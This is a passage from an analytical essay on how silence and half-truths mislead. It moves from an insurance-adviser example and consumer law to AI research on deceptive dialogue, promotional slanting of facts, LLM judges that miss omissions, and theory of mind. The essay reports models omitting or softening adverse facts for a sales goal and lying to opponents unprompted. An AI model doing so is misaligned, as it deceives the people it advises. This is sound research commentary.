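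Farmers could have avoided the accidents by leaving the cap closed, and many knew that opening it was bad practice, but they didn't know what might happen if they opened it. The FTC concluded that people can't reasonably avoid a danger unless they understand why the precaution matters. The same would be true of a website that told readers to "check your exclusions", because Ana would have no reason to think checking was worth the trouble.

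### Cake and contracts

American law on company shares also distinguishes half-truths from pure omissions. *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of around 3%. In 2016, a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. The company didn't discuss the new limit in its public offering documents. Its share price fell 41% in 2018, when it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined.

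In an investor's suit under a rule against misleading statements, the Supreme Court held unanimously that a pure omission does not break the rule, even if another regulation required the company to disclose the information. A legal note on Mondaq explains that half-truths still do. The Court illustrated the difference with a child who ate a whole cake. If he doesn't tell his parents, that is a pure omission, but if he tells them that he had dessert, that is a half-truth. The adviser also told a half-truth.

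*Omnicare* (2015) concerned a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it proves wrong. It may still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear, such as that the company never consulted a lawyer. The company need not mention every doubt, because reasonable investors don't expect every known fact to support an opinion. Similarly, if the adviser told Ana, "I believe you'd be covered", without having opened the policy, he would mislead her because she would assume he had looked at it.

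### Europe's average consumer

Under the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), a trader commits a misleading omission by leaving out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if this is likely to make that consumer decide differently. The trader need not have told a half-truth, so the directive covers some silences that the FTC could challenge only as unfair. Courts must allow for limits of space and time, and for anything the trader did to provide the information elsewhere.

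The directive describes the average consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The average reader of the insurer's website will not ski off-piste and would buy the same policy with or without the warning, so Ana might get little help from this test. She would do better if the insurer had aimed the policy at skiers, because the court would then consider the average member of that group. The directive gives special protection to people who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, but none of these applies to Ana, who is a sensible adult with unusual holiday plans.

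*Compass Banca* (2024) concerned how realistic this imaginary consumer has to be. According to Hinrichs and De Hert's *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (2025), an Italian bank presented customers with a loan contract and, at the same time, an optional insurance policy that covered risks unrelated to the loan. The Italian competition authority found that customers widely took the two for a single package, and fined the bank €4.7 million. An Italian court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the average consumer is perfectly rational or has the mental biases of real people.

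The Court of Justice replied that national courts may take biases into account, but the risk of a bias is not enough. There must be proof that the practice, in its particular circumstances, would materially distort the average consumer's behaviour. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a high threshold and expect courts in different countries to apply it differently.

The court also explained what "reasonably well-informed" means. According to *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the ruling, the phrase refers to what one can reasonably presume any consumer to know, not to information about the particular transaction. A judge might therefore presume that Ana knows travel policies have exclusions, but not that this policy excludes off-piste skiing. In effect, the judge assigns the consumer a prior belief. Under the directive, the test is not statistical, so the judge doesn't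 have to base that belief on a survey, and may partly be deciding how much protection consumers ought to have.

### Three ways to avoid guessing

Guessing what strangers assume is hard, so a speaker might look for a rule that makes it unnecessary, such as stating every exception, following a fixed list of things to disclose, or asking each listener what she needs to know.

Stating every exception works only if people read what he writes. The FTC's 1983 statement quotes a finding that "very few if any" readers of one company's advertisements read the fine print, and cites an expert witness's view that people would typically spend a few seconds at most on another company's advertisements. Both judgments are decades old and concern particular advertisements. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software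 companies. Only one or two in a thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part. People buying insurance for a dangerous holiday may be more careful, but the one-in-ten drop-out rate in our calculation was probably too low.

Better presentation can help, as it did with the redesigned mortgage form. Klass cites a proposal by Jolls and Sunstein that warnings should tell concrete stories of people who came to harm, because these affect consumers more than general statistics do. But a story about one skier's hospital bill would take up the space of several exclusions, so an insurer that states everything can make little of it memorable, and still has to choose what to put first and what to emphasise. Stating the obvious can also mislead, as the experiments on redundant remarks showed.

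With a fixed list of required disclosures, somebody else makes these choices in advance. When a trader invites consumers to buy something, the EU directive requires certain information, including the trader's address, the full price and the product's "main characteristics". Anyone can check for an address, but deciding whether an exclusion for off-piste skiing is a main characteristic of a travel policy takes some idea of who will buy it. A separate EU rule requires insurers to give customers a short standard document with a section headed "What is not insured?" This makes the exclusions easy to find, but the document is only a summary, so the insurer still has to decide which ones are important enough to include.

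A list also changes what a listener can infer from silence. Suppose Ana knows that insurers must list every excluded sport, and so raises her expected disclosure rate from 0.9 to 0.99. If off-piste skiing isn't on the list, her probability of an exclusion falls from 0.5 to 0.01, compared with 0.09 after the adviser's silence. This helps her a great deal if the insurer obeys the rule, but if it doesn't, she is more certain of something false than she was before. She may also trust the list too far and conclude that the policy covers a rescue helicopter, because nothing in a list of sports suggests otherwise.

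Asking the listener first is the most promising of the three. It would waste time on a website with a single exclusion, because the question takes as long to read as the warning, but it can be worthwhile with forty. Scuba diving might come thirtieth in the alphabetical list, where 4% of readers would see it. If the website instead asked people what they planned to do and showed them only the exclusions that applied, 81% of divers would see the warning, even if a tenth gave up at the question and a tenth of the rest before the warning.

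Asking also makes an omission in the speaker's reply more likely to mislead. If Ana tells the adviser that she will ski off-piste and he replies only that the policy "covers medical costs abroad", she has good reason to infer that it covers off-piste injuries. A court could reasonably interpret his reply the same way, because he knew her plans when he gave it.

He still has to choose his questions. "Are you doing any sports?" will work for Ana, but a customer who thinks of mountain walking as a stroll will say no. He could ask customers directly whether they think the policy covers off-piste skiing, but they would take the question as a warning, and he would again have to decide which of the forty exclusions to ask about.

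The adviser couldn't have learned of Ben's decision to duck under the rope by questioning him at the counter three weeks earlier, because Ben hadn't made it yet. To warn him, the adviser would have had to know that people who mean to stay on the marked runs sometimes leave them.

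## How well AI systems anticipate what a listener will assume

If an insurer replaced its adviser with a chatbot that could list every exclusion, the chatbot would still have to estimate what Ana assumes in order to choose well which ones to mention to her. Researchers have tested whether AI systems slant true information and whether they can track what other people know, but so far mostly in separate studies. They would have to combine the two to find out whether a system can predict whom its omissions will mislead.

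### What a direct test would need

For such a test, researchers would first recruit several hundred travellers as listeners and ask each how likely it is that a travel insurance policy excludes off-piste skiing. Half would then read that the policy "covers medical costs abroad", and the other half would read the same sentence with the exclusion added. Everyone would estimate the probability again, and say whether they planned to ski and how badly a large hospital bill would hurt them.

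These answers would show whether a false belief was created, like Ana's, or already held and left uncorrected, like Ben's. The longer sentence is included to check whether a warning would have worked, since a warning doesn't help a customer who skims past it.

Ben is also hard to study because he has never thought about exclusions, and asking him about one makes him think about it, just as the warning sign did on the mountain. Researchers could hide the question among twenty others. They could also ask only some participants beforehand and compare the groups, but that wouldn't show how much any one person changed.

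The AI system would take part only then. It would receive a description of each participant, perhaps with a few things the person had said, and advise them in a limited space. Without the limit, a system could list all forty exclusions for everybody without understanding anyone. If it may mention only one exclusion, it should warn Ana about off-piste skiing and a diver about diving. Cleo knows about both, so it should tell her about an unusual exclusion.

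The researchers could also ask the system to predict what each customer will believe. They would have to score each prediction separately, because customers interpret omissions so differently that a system could predict the average belief correctly while being wrong about every individual.

### Scoring a speaker by the listener's beliefs

The closest published measure comes from Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*. They take a list of facts, mark each as true (1) or false (0), and add up how far the listener's beliefs are from these values before and after a conversation. If the speaker spoke n times, the "belief misalignment" is

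(distance after − distance before) / n

The off-piste exclusion is real, so its value is 1. When the adviser speaks, Ana's probability for it falls from 0.5 to 0.09. Her distance from the truth grows from 0.5 to 0.91, and the adviser's score is the difference, 0.41. He scores about 0.05 with Cleo and almost nothing with Ben, although Ben is furthest from the truth. The measure therefore counts false beliefs the adviser creates, but not those the listener already held and he leaves uncorrected. He also scores 0.41 with Dan, who never skis, because the formula ignores how much the exclusion matters to the listener.

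Abdulhai and colleagues had language models talk to each other in four tasks: a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy, a charity worker asks someone to donate some or all of a $2 bonus, and two players bargain over books, hats and balls. The eight models, all now old, included GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama 3.1. A separate language model estimated the listener's beliefs as the conversation went on.

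Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. But a measure of how much the listener's beliefs moved in any direction, even towards the truth, correlated at 0.74. The ratings therefore support looking at the listener's beliefs, but are weaker evidence that belief misalignment is the right formula.

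Without being told to deceive, the models averaged 0.41 on a deception scale from 0 to 1. As a house seller, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.20 before it was trained to follow instructions and 0.67 after. In the nutrition task, its score fell from 0.52 to 0.33 after the same training. The researchers conclude that this training reduces deception in cooperative tasks but can increase it where deception is advantageous.

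The meaning of any single score is less clear. An honest speaker brings the listener closer to the truth and so has a negative raw score. In the house task, the raw scores mostly ran from −1 to 0.5. If the researchers rescaled this range linearly to 0–1, a seller who left the buyer as well informed as before would score 0.67. The average house seller, at about 0.42, would then have left the buyer better informed. Researchers can still use the scores to rank models, but the scores don't establish that a typical model misled its listener overall.

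The measure can also serve as a training signal. The researchers rewarded a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for keeping misalignment low in the house task. The trained model scored 0.11 on misalignment, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-following version, but its task success was also lower (0.40 against 0.53). Telling models to be honest was less reliable. The instruction lowered the misalignment score of Google's Gemma 2 from 0.48 to 0.33, but a much larger Llama model scored 0.75 with the same instruction.

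The measure's main weakness here is how it treats silence. The listener in the researchers' mathematical model believes what the speaker states, with a small allowance for error, and keeps his earlier belief about anything the speaker leaves out. He is much like the literal listener described earlier, so no omission can mislead him.

In the experiments, a language model guessed the listener's beliefs, and its guesses could in principle reflect an inference from silence. The researchers' example of deception by omission suggests caution about assuming that they did. A charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen, without mentioning that the charity has not yet helped a hundred children and lacks the staff the donor imagines. The researchers attribute the conversation's score of 0.25 to these omissions. But according to the beliefs they list, the donor held both false beliefs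 before the conversation. The score comes from two other changes in the donor's listed beliefs. The donor came to think that the charity had high running costs, and stopped believing in the kitchen, though the model probably guessed this second change wrongly, since the worker had been describing the kitchen throughout.

Abdulhai and colleagues also excluded cases in which a listener infers one fact from another, because human annotators would have found them hard to judge reliably. They give the example of a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, which leads the buyer to assume it has many bedrooms too. Excluding such cases is understandable, but it leaves out many of the default inferences by which true statements mislead.

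### Six facts and a sales target

A chatbot working for an insurer might leave out unfavourable facts. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested for this kind of omission with 160 scenarios from eight areas, including finance and healthcare. Each scenario contains six facts, three for a decision and three against it. A model summarises them once as neutral advice and once on behalf of an organisation that wants a particular result, such as more enrolments. The study covered twelve models or versions of models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, all older than today's strongest.

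With neutral instructions, the models included 99.3% of the favourable facts and 99.6% of the adverse ones. When given a goal to promote, they included 98.9% and 98.5% respectively, but the share of summaries that left out at least one fact rose from 3.2% to 7.1%.

The goal had a larger effect on order and wording. Across all pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact, the favourable fact came first about 11 percentage points more often when the model had something to promote. A second model scored the wording of each sentence as 1 if it favoured the organisation's goal, −1 if it did the opposite and 0 if it was neutral. The goal raised the average score by 0.20.

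In one scenario, a family is choosing a health insurance plan. According to the neutral summary, the family could pay up to $8,900 a year, and the plan does not cover services outside its network except in listed emergencies. In the promotional version, the maximum becomes "just $8,900", and the exclusion appears under the heading "Emergency safety net". The promotional version omits nothing, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the exclusion for a benefit.

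Order also matters because some readers stop partway, as they did with the insurer's alphabetical list. A summary that moves the bad news to the end omits it for those readers, even if someone counting the facts would find all six.

To check their scores, the researchers showed two annotators 50 pairs of summaries without saying which was promotional. The annotators judged the promotional summary more misleading 56% of the time in the 25 pairs with the highest scores, and 14% of the time in the 25 with the lowest. But they had all six facts in front of them and had to guess what a reader would think, as Cleo did with Ana. Adding an instruction not to soften or leave out any fact cut the shift in wording by nearly two-thirds in the two models the researchers tried it on.

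Giannouris and colleagues decided in advance which facts mattered, with one of them reviewing every fact and keeping it only if it could plausibly affect the recipient's decision. This let them compare the two summaries precisely, but the models never had to work out what was important. An insurance chatbot has to pick the off-piste exclusion out of forty exclusions for a customer who may not have mentioned skiing. A model could keep all six facts in every scenario and still be very bad at choosing which exclusion to mention.

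### Checking for what is missing

Companies often use one language model to judge another's work, and the judge could look for misleading omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that judges are bad at this. They studied notes that AI systems draft from medical consultations. Three published audits had found that omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in such notes. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. In 298 copies a fact was missing, and in the other 202 something was added or altered.

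A judge read the transcript and scored one note at a time. The researchers measured how often it gave the flawed note a lower score than the sound one, where guessing would score 50%. Across eight versions of the judge, the rate was 79% to 94% when the error was an addition or alteration, and 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Another judge they tested, which their own company uses, scored 52% on omissions.

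Their explanation is that a judge can check a false statement against the transcript, but an omission leaves no text in the note to check. Telling the judge to look for missing information, or asking it eight times, made little difference. It helped more to have the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each in the note. With one prompt of this kind, the judge caught 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. The main judges ran without extended reasoning, so judges that use it may do better but cost more to run.

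Doctors may not share the weakness. In another study, cited by Fox and colleagues, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

The same problem appears in the charity example. A judge that checked each of the worker's statements for deception found none. The JANUS count of omitted facts is more trustworthy because its judge had a list of six facts to look for. That judge agreed with a human on 98% of the 600 decisions checked.

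Even a perfect check of this kind would not show whether a note misleads anyone. Doctors expect notes to record allergies, so if a note leaves out a penicillin allergy, the next doctor may conclude that the patient doesn't have one, whereas she would conclude nothing from the absence of the patient's cat's name. The judges were worst at catching an omission when the same fact appeared under another heading, but a doctor who reads the whole note will still find it there.

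Fox and colleagues graded how serious it would be to lose each fact, which is a rough measure of the stakes. Without guidance, two language models grading the same facts agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With written criteria and a different pair of models, agreement rose to 0.66. Anyone who includes stakes in a test of omissions will probably need to use similar criteria or ask the listeners.

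Few tests of AI deception cover omission. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks. All 50 test for made-up content, nine test for omission, and three touch on what the survey calls pragmatic distortion, meaning true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. The researchers point out that someone has to specify what the speaker should have said to test for omission, and judge what the listener would infer to test for pragmatic distortion. A test for the adviser's half-truth would require both steps.

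### Keeping track of what someone knows

To anticipate Ana's mistake, a system needs theory of mind, the ability to represent what another person believes, wants and will infer. Tests of this ability published in 2026 seem at first to contradict each other.

*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict what a character will do next. In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog in a park, and the dog stops beside an injured person, out of Mark's sight. Mark will look for his dog, since he doesn't know about the injured person, but many models answer that he will call for help. On 500 questions of this kind, each with two possible answers, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69% and GPT-5.4 scored 61%. Two people who tried 50 of them scored 92%. An AI adviser that made the same error would know about the off-piste exclusion and treat Ana as though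 she did too.

Models did much better in a game from Ackerman (2026), *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*. Characters walk in and out of a room while others move objects between containers, and at the end someone has to say what is in one of the containers. If that person is the player's teammate, the player can tell them the answer but loses half a point for doing so. Speaking is therefore worthwhile only if the teammate would otherwise get it wrong. The adviser's problem is very similar, except that speaking takes up a customer's reading time instead of losing half a point.

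Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. When models had to act without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones matched the human players at judging what a teammate knew. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect. Models that reasoned also used the skill to lie to opponents without being told to, as one would expect from Kornai's argument about communication and deception.

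Without reasoning, models tended to speak too much and told teammates things they already believed. A chatbot with this habit would warn Cleo about off-piste skiing. The warning would take only five seconds of her time, but if the chatbot had room for only one, she wouldn't hear about the exclusion she didn't know about.

What the models were told may partly explain why the two sets of results differ. Ackerman's rules make it obvious that the player has to consider who knows what, while nothing in the story about Mark draws attention to it. When Yang and colleagues told models to consider what each character knew, accuracy rose by about 15 points on average and the best model reached 85%. So models appear to have more of this ability than they use unprompted, and an insurer might get better advice from its chatbot by telling it to think about what each customer already knows.

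*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) reports a similar result. In its game, two copies of a model each receive a profession and have to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. When only one player knew the other's profession, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always chose correctly, while most of the other models, which were generally much smaller, managed 20% to 30%. When neither player knew, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew. The study used only ten scenarios, so the exact percentages mean little. But an adviser dealing with Ben faces the same kind of task, because the adviser has to account for what Ben has never been told.

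A model can also answer questions correctly while misjudging what people know. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to list everything the characters in 895 short stories believed, and then to label each belief. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly labelled whether a belief was private, shared or public between 56% and 75% of the time. Some models answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but credited a character with knowing about an event that had happened in her absence. Most of the reference answers came from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers had checked against human answers for 21 stories, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference answers.

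All these models are older than today's strongest, and Ackerman's results improved quickly from one generation to the next. Current systems may therefore no longer make Mark call for help.

Better scores on these tests would answer only part of the question. In the stories and in Ackerman's game, what a person knows depends on what she has seen, so a careful reader can work it out by tracking who was in the room. That method can't show what Ana assumes about insurance, because she already held her assumptions when the conversation began. A language model may be good at guessing what customers typically assume, because it has learned from so much of their writing. Even the old models that Hu and colleagues used could partly predict when people take "some" to mean "not all". But a model would probably find it harder to tell how Ana's assumptions differ from Cleo's before either has said much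 about herself.

### Combining the measurements

Researchers have already built most of the parts of a direct test, but in different experiments.

| | Belief before | Message with and without the fact | Belief afterwards | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues | A language model guesses it | No | A language model guesses it | Buyers have preferences, but the score leaves them out |
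| Giannouris and colleagues | No | No, the same six facts under two sets of instructions | No, annotators judge which summary misleads | The researchers choose facts that matter |
| Fox and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Models grade how serious each loss is |
| Ackerman | Follows from the story | The model chooses whether to speak | Follows from the story | The same number of points for every answer |

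The most important missing part is a human listener. Simulating one would be much cheaper, and developers who want to train a system on thousands of conversations may have to. But a simulated listener that infers nothing from an omission can lead a system to give the wrong warning.

Suppose the policy also refuses claims made more than a day late, and the chatbot has room to tell Ana about either this deadline or the off-piste exclusion, but not both. She thinks there is a 0.3 chance of such a deadline. She doesn't expect advisers to mention details like that, so her estimate stays at 0.3 if the chatbot leaves it out, and telling her would bring her 0.7 closer to the truth. Her estimate that off-piste skiing is excluded starts at 0.5 but falls to 0.09 if nobody mentions it, so a warning would bring her 0.91 closer. If both facts matter to her equally, the chatbot should warn her about off-piste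 skiing. A system trained with a listener who infers nothing from silence would tell her about the deadline instead. For that listener, the off-piste estimate would stay at 0.5, and the warning would bring her only 0.5 closer.

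## Whether predicting a listener's beliefs depends on values

Developers who want a simulated listener to react to silence as Ana does have to predict what she will believe. Her belief about the exclusion is a fact about her, so a machine might learn it as it learns other facts. If it could learn this without learning what she values, an AI could avoid giving people false beliefs while knowing very little about what they care about.

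### The case that it does not

Writers on AI alignment sometimes distinguish common sense about facts from common sense that depends on values. A system can learn how substances affect the body by studying enough biology, but it can't learn which ones are poisons in the same way, because calling something a poison partly expresses a desire to avoid its effects. Two people can agree about everything vodka does to the liver and still disagree about whether it is a poison. Similarly, a system might predict that a cancer drug will raise both a thyroid hormone and serotonin by 5%, without knowing that patients will mind the change in serotonin much more if it alters their mood.

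By this test, predicting what Ana will believe doesn't depend on values, just as predicting a hormone level doesn't. After the adviser's silence, she gives the exclusion a probability of 0.09. The policy does contain the exclusion, so her belief is wrong whatever anyone values. Someone who knew both facts could report that the silence had moved her away from the truth without having any opinion about the value of skiing, money or avoiding injury.

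A commenter in an online discussion of manipulation by AI argued that what is true doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so there may be a value-neutral way to share it, such as telling people the facts that will surprise them most. The commenter also thought it wasn't very hard to measure whether someone has understood something, since teachers do it all the time. Another participant replied that nobody can learn everything, so the truths a person knows depend partly on her goals.

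In the insurance office, surprise would be a poor guide to which facts to tell Ana. She thinks there is an even chance of an exclusion, so hearing about one would surprise her much less than hearing that the insurer's founder kept a tiger. The commenter also suggested choosing facts by their value to the listener, estimated from a rough model of her beliefs and preferences. That method would leave out the tiger, but it depends on knowing her preferences.

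So it is hard to keep values out of the choice of what to tell her. They might also affect the prediction itself in several ways.

### What listeners expect to hear

People expect a speaker to mention what matters. Ana's expected disclosure rate, d, therefore depends on how important she thinks the exclusion will seem to the adviser. If she assumes he knows that she skis, d is 0.9 and his silence lowers her probability of the exclusion from 0.5 to 0.09. If she thinks he doesn't know, she has little reason to expect him to bring up off-piste skiing. If d is then 0.2, his silence lowers the probability only to 0.44. Her expected loss without extra cover is about £133 instead of £27, so she buys the cover for £30.

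To foresee this, a predictor has to know that exclusions for skiing matter to skiers and that Ana expects advisers to know it too. But it needs to know only what she thinks the adviser will consider important, which may differ from what is important. She doesn't expect him to mention the rule against late claims, even though a late claim could cost her as much as an excluded one. Suppose the adviser has seen this rule ruin people and assumes that any customer would expect to hear about it. If he puts her d at 0.9, he will predict that his silence lowers her probability of such a rule from 0.3 to 0.04. Her probability actually stays at 0.3, so his better judgement about what matters has made his prediction less accurate.

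A predictor could also avoid judging how important each exclusion is by surveying thousands of customers about which exclusions they expect to hear about. This would work well for skiing, which insurers have covered and excluded for decades, but not for an electric board that came on to the market last month. The obvious way to guess whether its riders expect a warning is to consider how much an exclusion would matter to them. Knowing what people care about is therefore not strictly necessary here, but it makes new cases much easier to predict from old ones.

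### Telling beliefs from desires

Now suppose a predictor learns about customers only from what they buy. Two customers each have a 1% chance of being injured off-piste. One gives the exclusion a probability of 0.09, and an unpaid hospital bill would be as bad for her as losing £100,000. The other gives it a probability of 0.9, but she has wealthy parents, so the same bill would be only as bad for her as losing £10,000. Each woman's expected loss if she is injured is therefore £9,000, and with a 1% chance of injury, each will pay up to £90 for extra cover. Their purchases will look identical, although only one of them is badly wrong about the policy.

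Economists and philosophers call a version of this difficulty the problem of state-dependent utility, which arises because the same prize can be worth more to someone in some circumstances than in others. Leonard Savage showed that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, she acts as though she had definite probabilities. But those probabilities are unique only if the observer has already decided which prizes are worth the same to her in every circumstance.

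Suppose, for example, that Ana is indifferent between a bet that pays £10 if the Swiss franc rises and one that pays £10 if it falls. If pounds are worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks a rise and a fall equally likely. Now suppose a franc will be worth £1 after a rise and 80p after a fall, so the prizes are 10 francs and 12.5 francs. An observer who assumed that francs, not pounds, were worth the same to her in both cases would explain the same indifference by concluding that she gives a rise a probability of 0.56.

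A doctor or an adviser has to separate beliefs from preferences before combining them. Many people think that a medical decision should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's preferences. An adviser should similarly combine what he knows about the policy with how badly a bill would hurt Ana.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They model a person as a reward function R, which assigns a value to everything she might do, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes her biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only her behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who watched Ana decline the extra cover could therefore explain that choice, and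 everything else she ever does, in several ways.

| What Ana wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| To avoid a large bill | Fairly sensibly, but with a false belief about the policy |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| To do anything except what she does | By always choosing what she wants least |
| Nothing | She would behave this way whatever she wanted |

More observation won't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows how Ana would act in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do in such cases, doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any reasonable programming language, the three silly explanations are among the simplest that fit, since they need little more than a description of what Ana does.

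The sensible explanation needs many details about where she goes wrong and by how much. For example, a full account of someone's wants and errors would have to include the fact that the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both her wants and her competence also adds almost no complexity, so "she wants to avoid a large bill and is fairly competent" is about as simple as "she wants a large bill and is hopeless at getting one".

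The theorem is about wants, but the same difficulty affects beliefs, because an observer who is wrong about one will usually be wrong about the other. *The Pointers Problem* says the argument applies to extracting human values "(or beliefs)" with standard machine learning.

The same action can fit opposite desires when they are combined with opposite beliefs. In a poker game, Alice has a hand that only four tens would beat, but Bob has been playing as confidently as if he held them. She calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and judge from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he does have them.

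If Alice were a computer program, we could work out her goal by inspecting the code. A program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half has the goal of making money, while one that estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half has the goal of losing. But this works only if the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" really estimates that chance, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

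Predictors can ask Ana how likely she thinks an exclusion is, rather than relying on purchases or poker hands. Language models also learn from huge amounts of text in which people say what they believe, want and regret, including many complaints that begin "I thought I was covered". These statements solve most of the problem in the insurance office.

Predicting a listener's beliefs still requires an assumption, because the data would also fit a woman who always says the opposite of what she believes, given suitable beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because they include a view of what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. Here it is enough to assume that a customer with no reason to lie usually means what she says, which doesn't require deciding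 whether skiing off-piste is worth the risk.

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that an interpreter must make two assumptions about another person, which Lillehammer explains in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* as his "principle of charity". She must assume that the person's thoughts are mostly consistent, so that someone who thinks Harry is a bachelor also thinks he is unmarried. She must also assume that the person responds to the world much as she would, with largely the same beliefs and desires. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* reports Davidson's view that nobody can attribute beliefs correctly without being sensitive to norms of rationality.

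If Davidson was right, an interpreter who thought that Ana might want an unpaid hospital bill would have trouble working out any of her beliefs. If she asked, "Am I covered if I break a leg?", he couldn't tell whether "yes" would be good news to her.

Lillehammer accepts Davidson's theory of mind for the sake of argument and finds that it supports agreement only on a limited range of fairly basic values. Davidson himself thought questions of fairness, justice and social welfare were remote from the values an interpreter must assume. Tastes can also differ, as when one person prefers ice cream and another pickled eels. So an adviser would have to assume that Ana dislikes pain and poverty, but could think her holiday is a waste of money. Davidson's interpreter starts from her own desires, but a machine without desires could presumably start from those of a typical human.

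### What people call normal

Ana expects the adviser to do what advisers normally do. People's idea of what is normal seems to depend partly on what they approve of. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, divided 92 Americans into three groups and asked them about twenty subjects, from television to tax evasion. One group estimated the average amount of each, another the ideal amount, and the third a normal amount.

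| | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Servings of vegetables a month | 34.8 | 67.7 | 52.0 |
| Lies told a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.8 | 4.0 | 18.5 |

For fourteen of the twenty topics, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal. Late doctors were one of the exceptions. The averages alone accounted for 93% of the variation in what people called normal, and adding the ideals raised this to 96%. The increase looks small because the amounts ranged from a few hours of television to about two thousand calories, so even a crude guess at the average would predict most of the differences between topics.

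The effect also appeared without the word "normal". In another study, 542 people rated fictional examples of eight categories, including grandmothers, salads and hospitals. The grandmother they rated most average loved her grandchildren but was occasionally grumpy and wanted to be alone. They thought a sweet, pleasant one who told stories and knitted was less average but a better example of a grandmother. Averageness alone explained 50% of the variation in how good an example people thought each one was, and adding ideals raised this to 87%.

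This could affect what Ana infers from silence. Suppose that advisers mention the off-piste exclusion 80% of the time and that she thinks they should always mention it. If her idea of a normal adviser is halfway between the two, her d is 0.9, and she declines the extra cover as before. If she had used the true rate of 0.8, she would have put the probability of an exclusion at 0.17, expected to lose £50 without the extra cover, and bought it. An adviser who knew exactly how often his colleagues mention exclusions, but not how often customers think they should, would underestimate how far his silence misled her.

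But a predictor can learn people's ideals by asking them, as it learns their averages, without having to share those ideals. It is also unclear whether expectations about speakers behave like judgements of what is normal or like estimates of an average, which people seem able to make without being influenced by their ideals. In a further experiment, Bear and Knobe showed 302 people pictures of a hundred examples of an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar", for a second each. Every stagnar had a grade from A to F for how well it worked. People who then had to produce a normal stagnar shifted its length towards the best one. Those who had to produce an average stagnar did not, and if anything shifted its length slightly away. If Ana's d comes from estimating how often advisers speak up, her ideals may not affect it.

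### Which false beliefs count

The adviser leaves Ana with many false beliefs. She may be wrong about the exclusion, the deadline for claims, the year the insurer was founded and how many people work there. Anyone judging whether he has left her better informed must decide which of these beliefs to count and how to weigh them.

Giving each false belief equal weight is not neutral, because the result depends on how one divides the beliefs up. If off-piste skiing is one item on the list, correcting Ana about it removes one false belief. If the list has separate items for skiing, snowboarding and ski touring off the marked runs, the same correction removes three. Abdulhai and colleagues' measure of deception adds up the listener's errors over a list of facts, so its score also depends partly on the choices of whoever writes the list.

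The cancer example suggests a way round this, though it would not work for the adviser. "Side effects" is easier to define than "important side effects", which depends on what people value, so one could tell a system to minimize all side effects and check any that remain with a human. If the adviser tried to prevent every false belief and asked Ana about any that remained, nearly all of them would remain. He would again have to read out forty pages of exclusions, as well as irrelevant details such as the company's history.

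He can instead weight each fact by how much it matters to Ana. Her plans and savings show that the exclusion matters to her and that the date of the insurer's founding doesn't. This requires him to know her values, but not to have an opinion about what she should care about.

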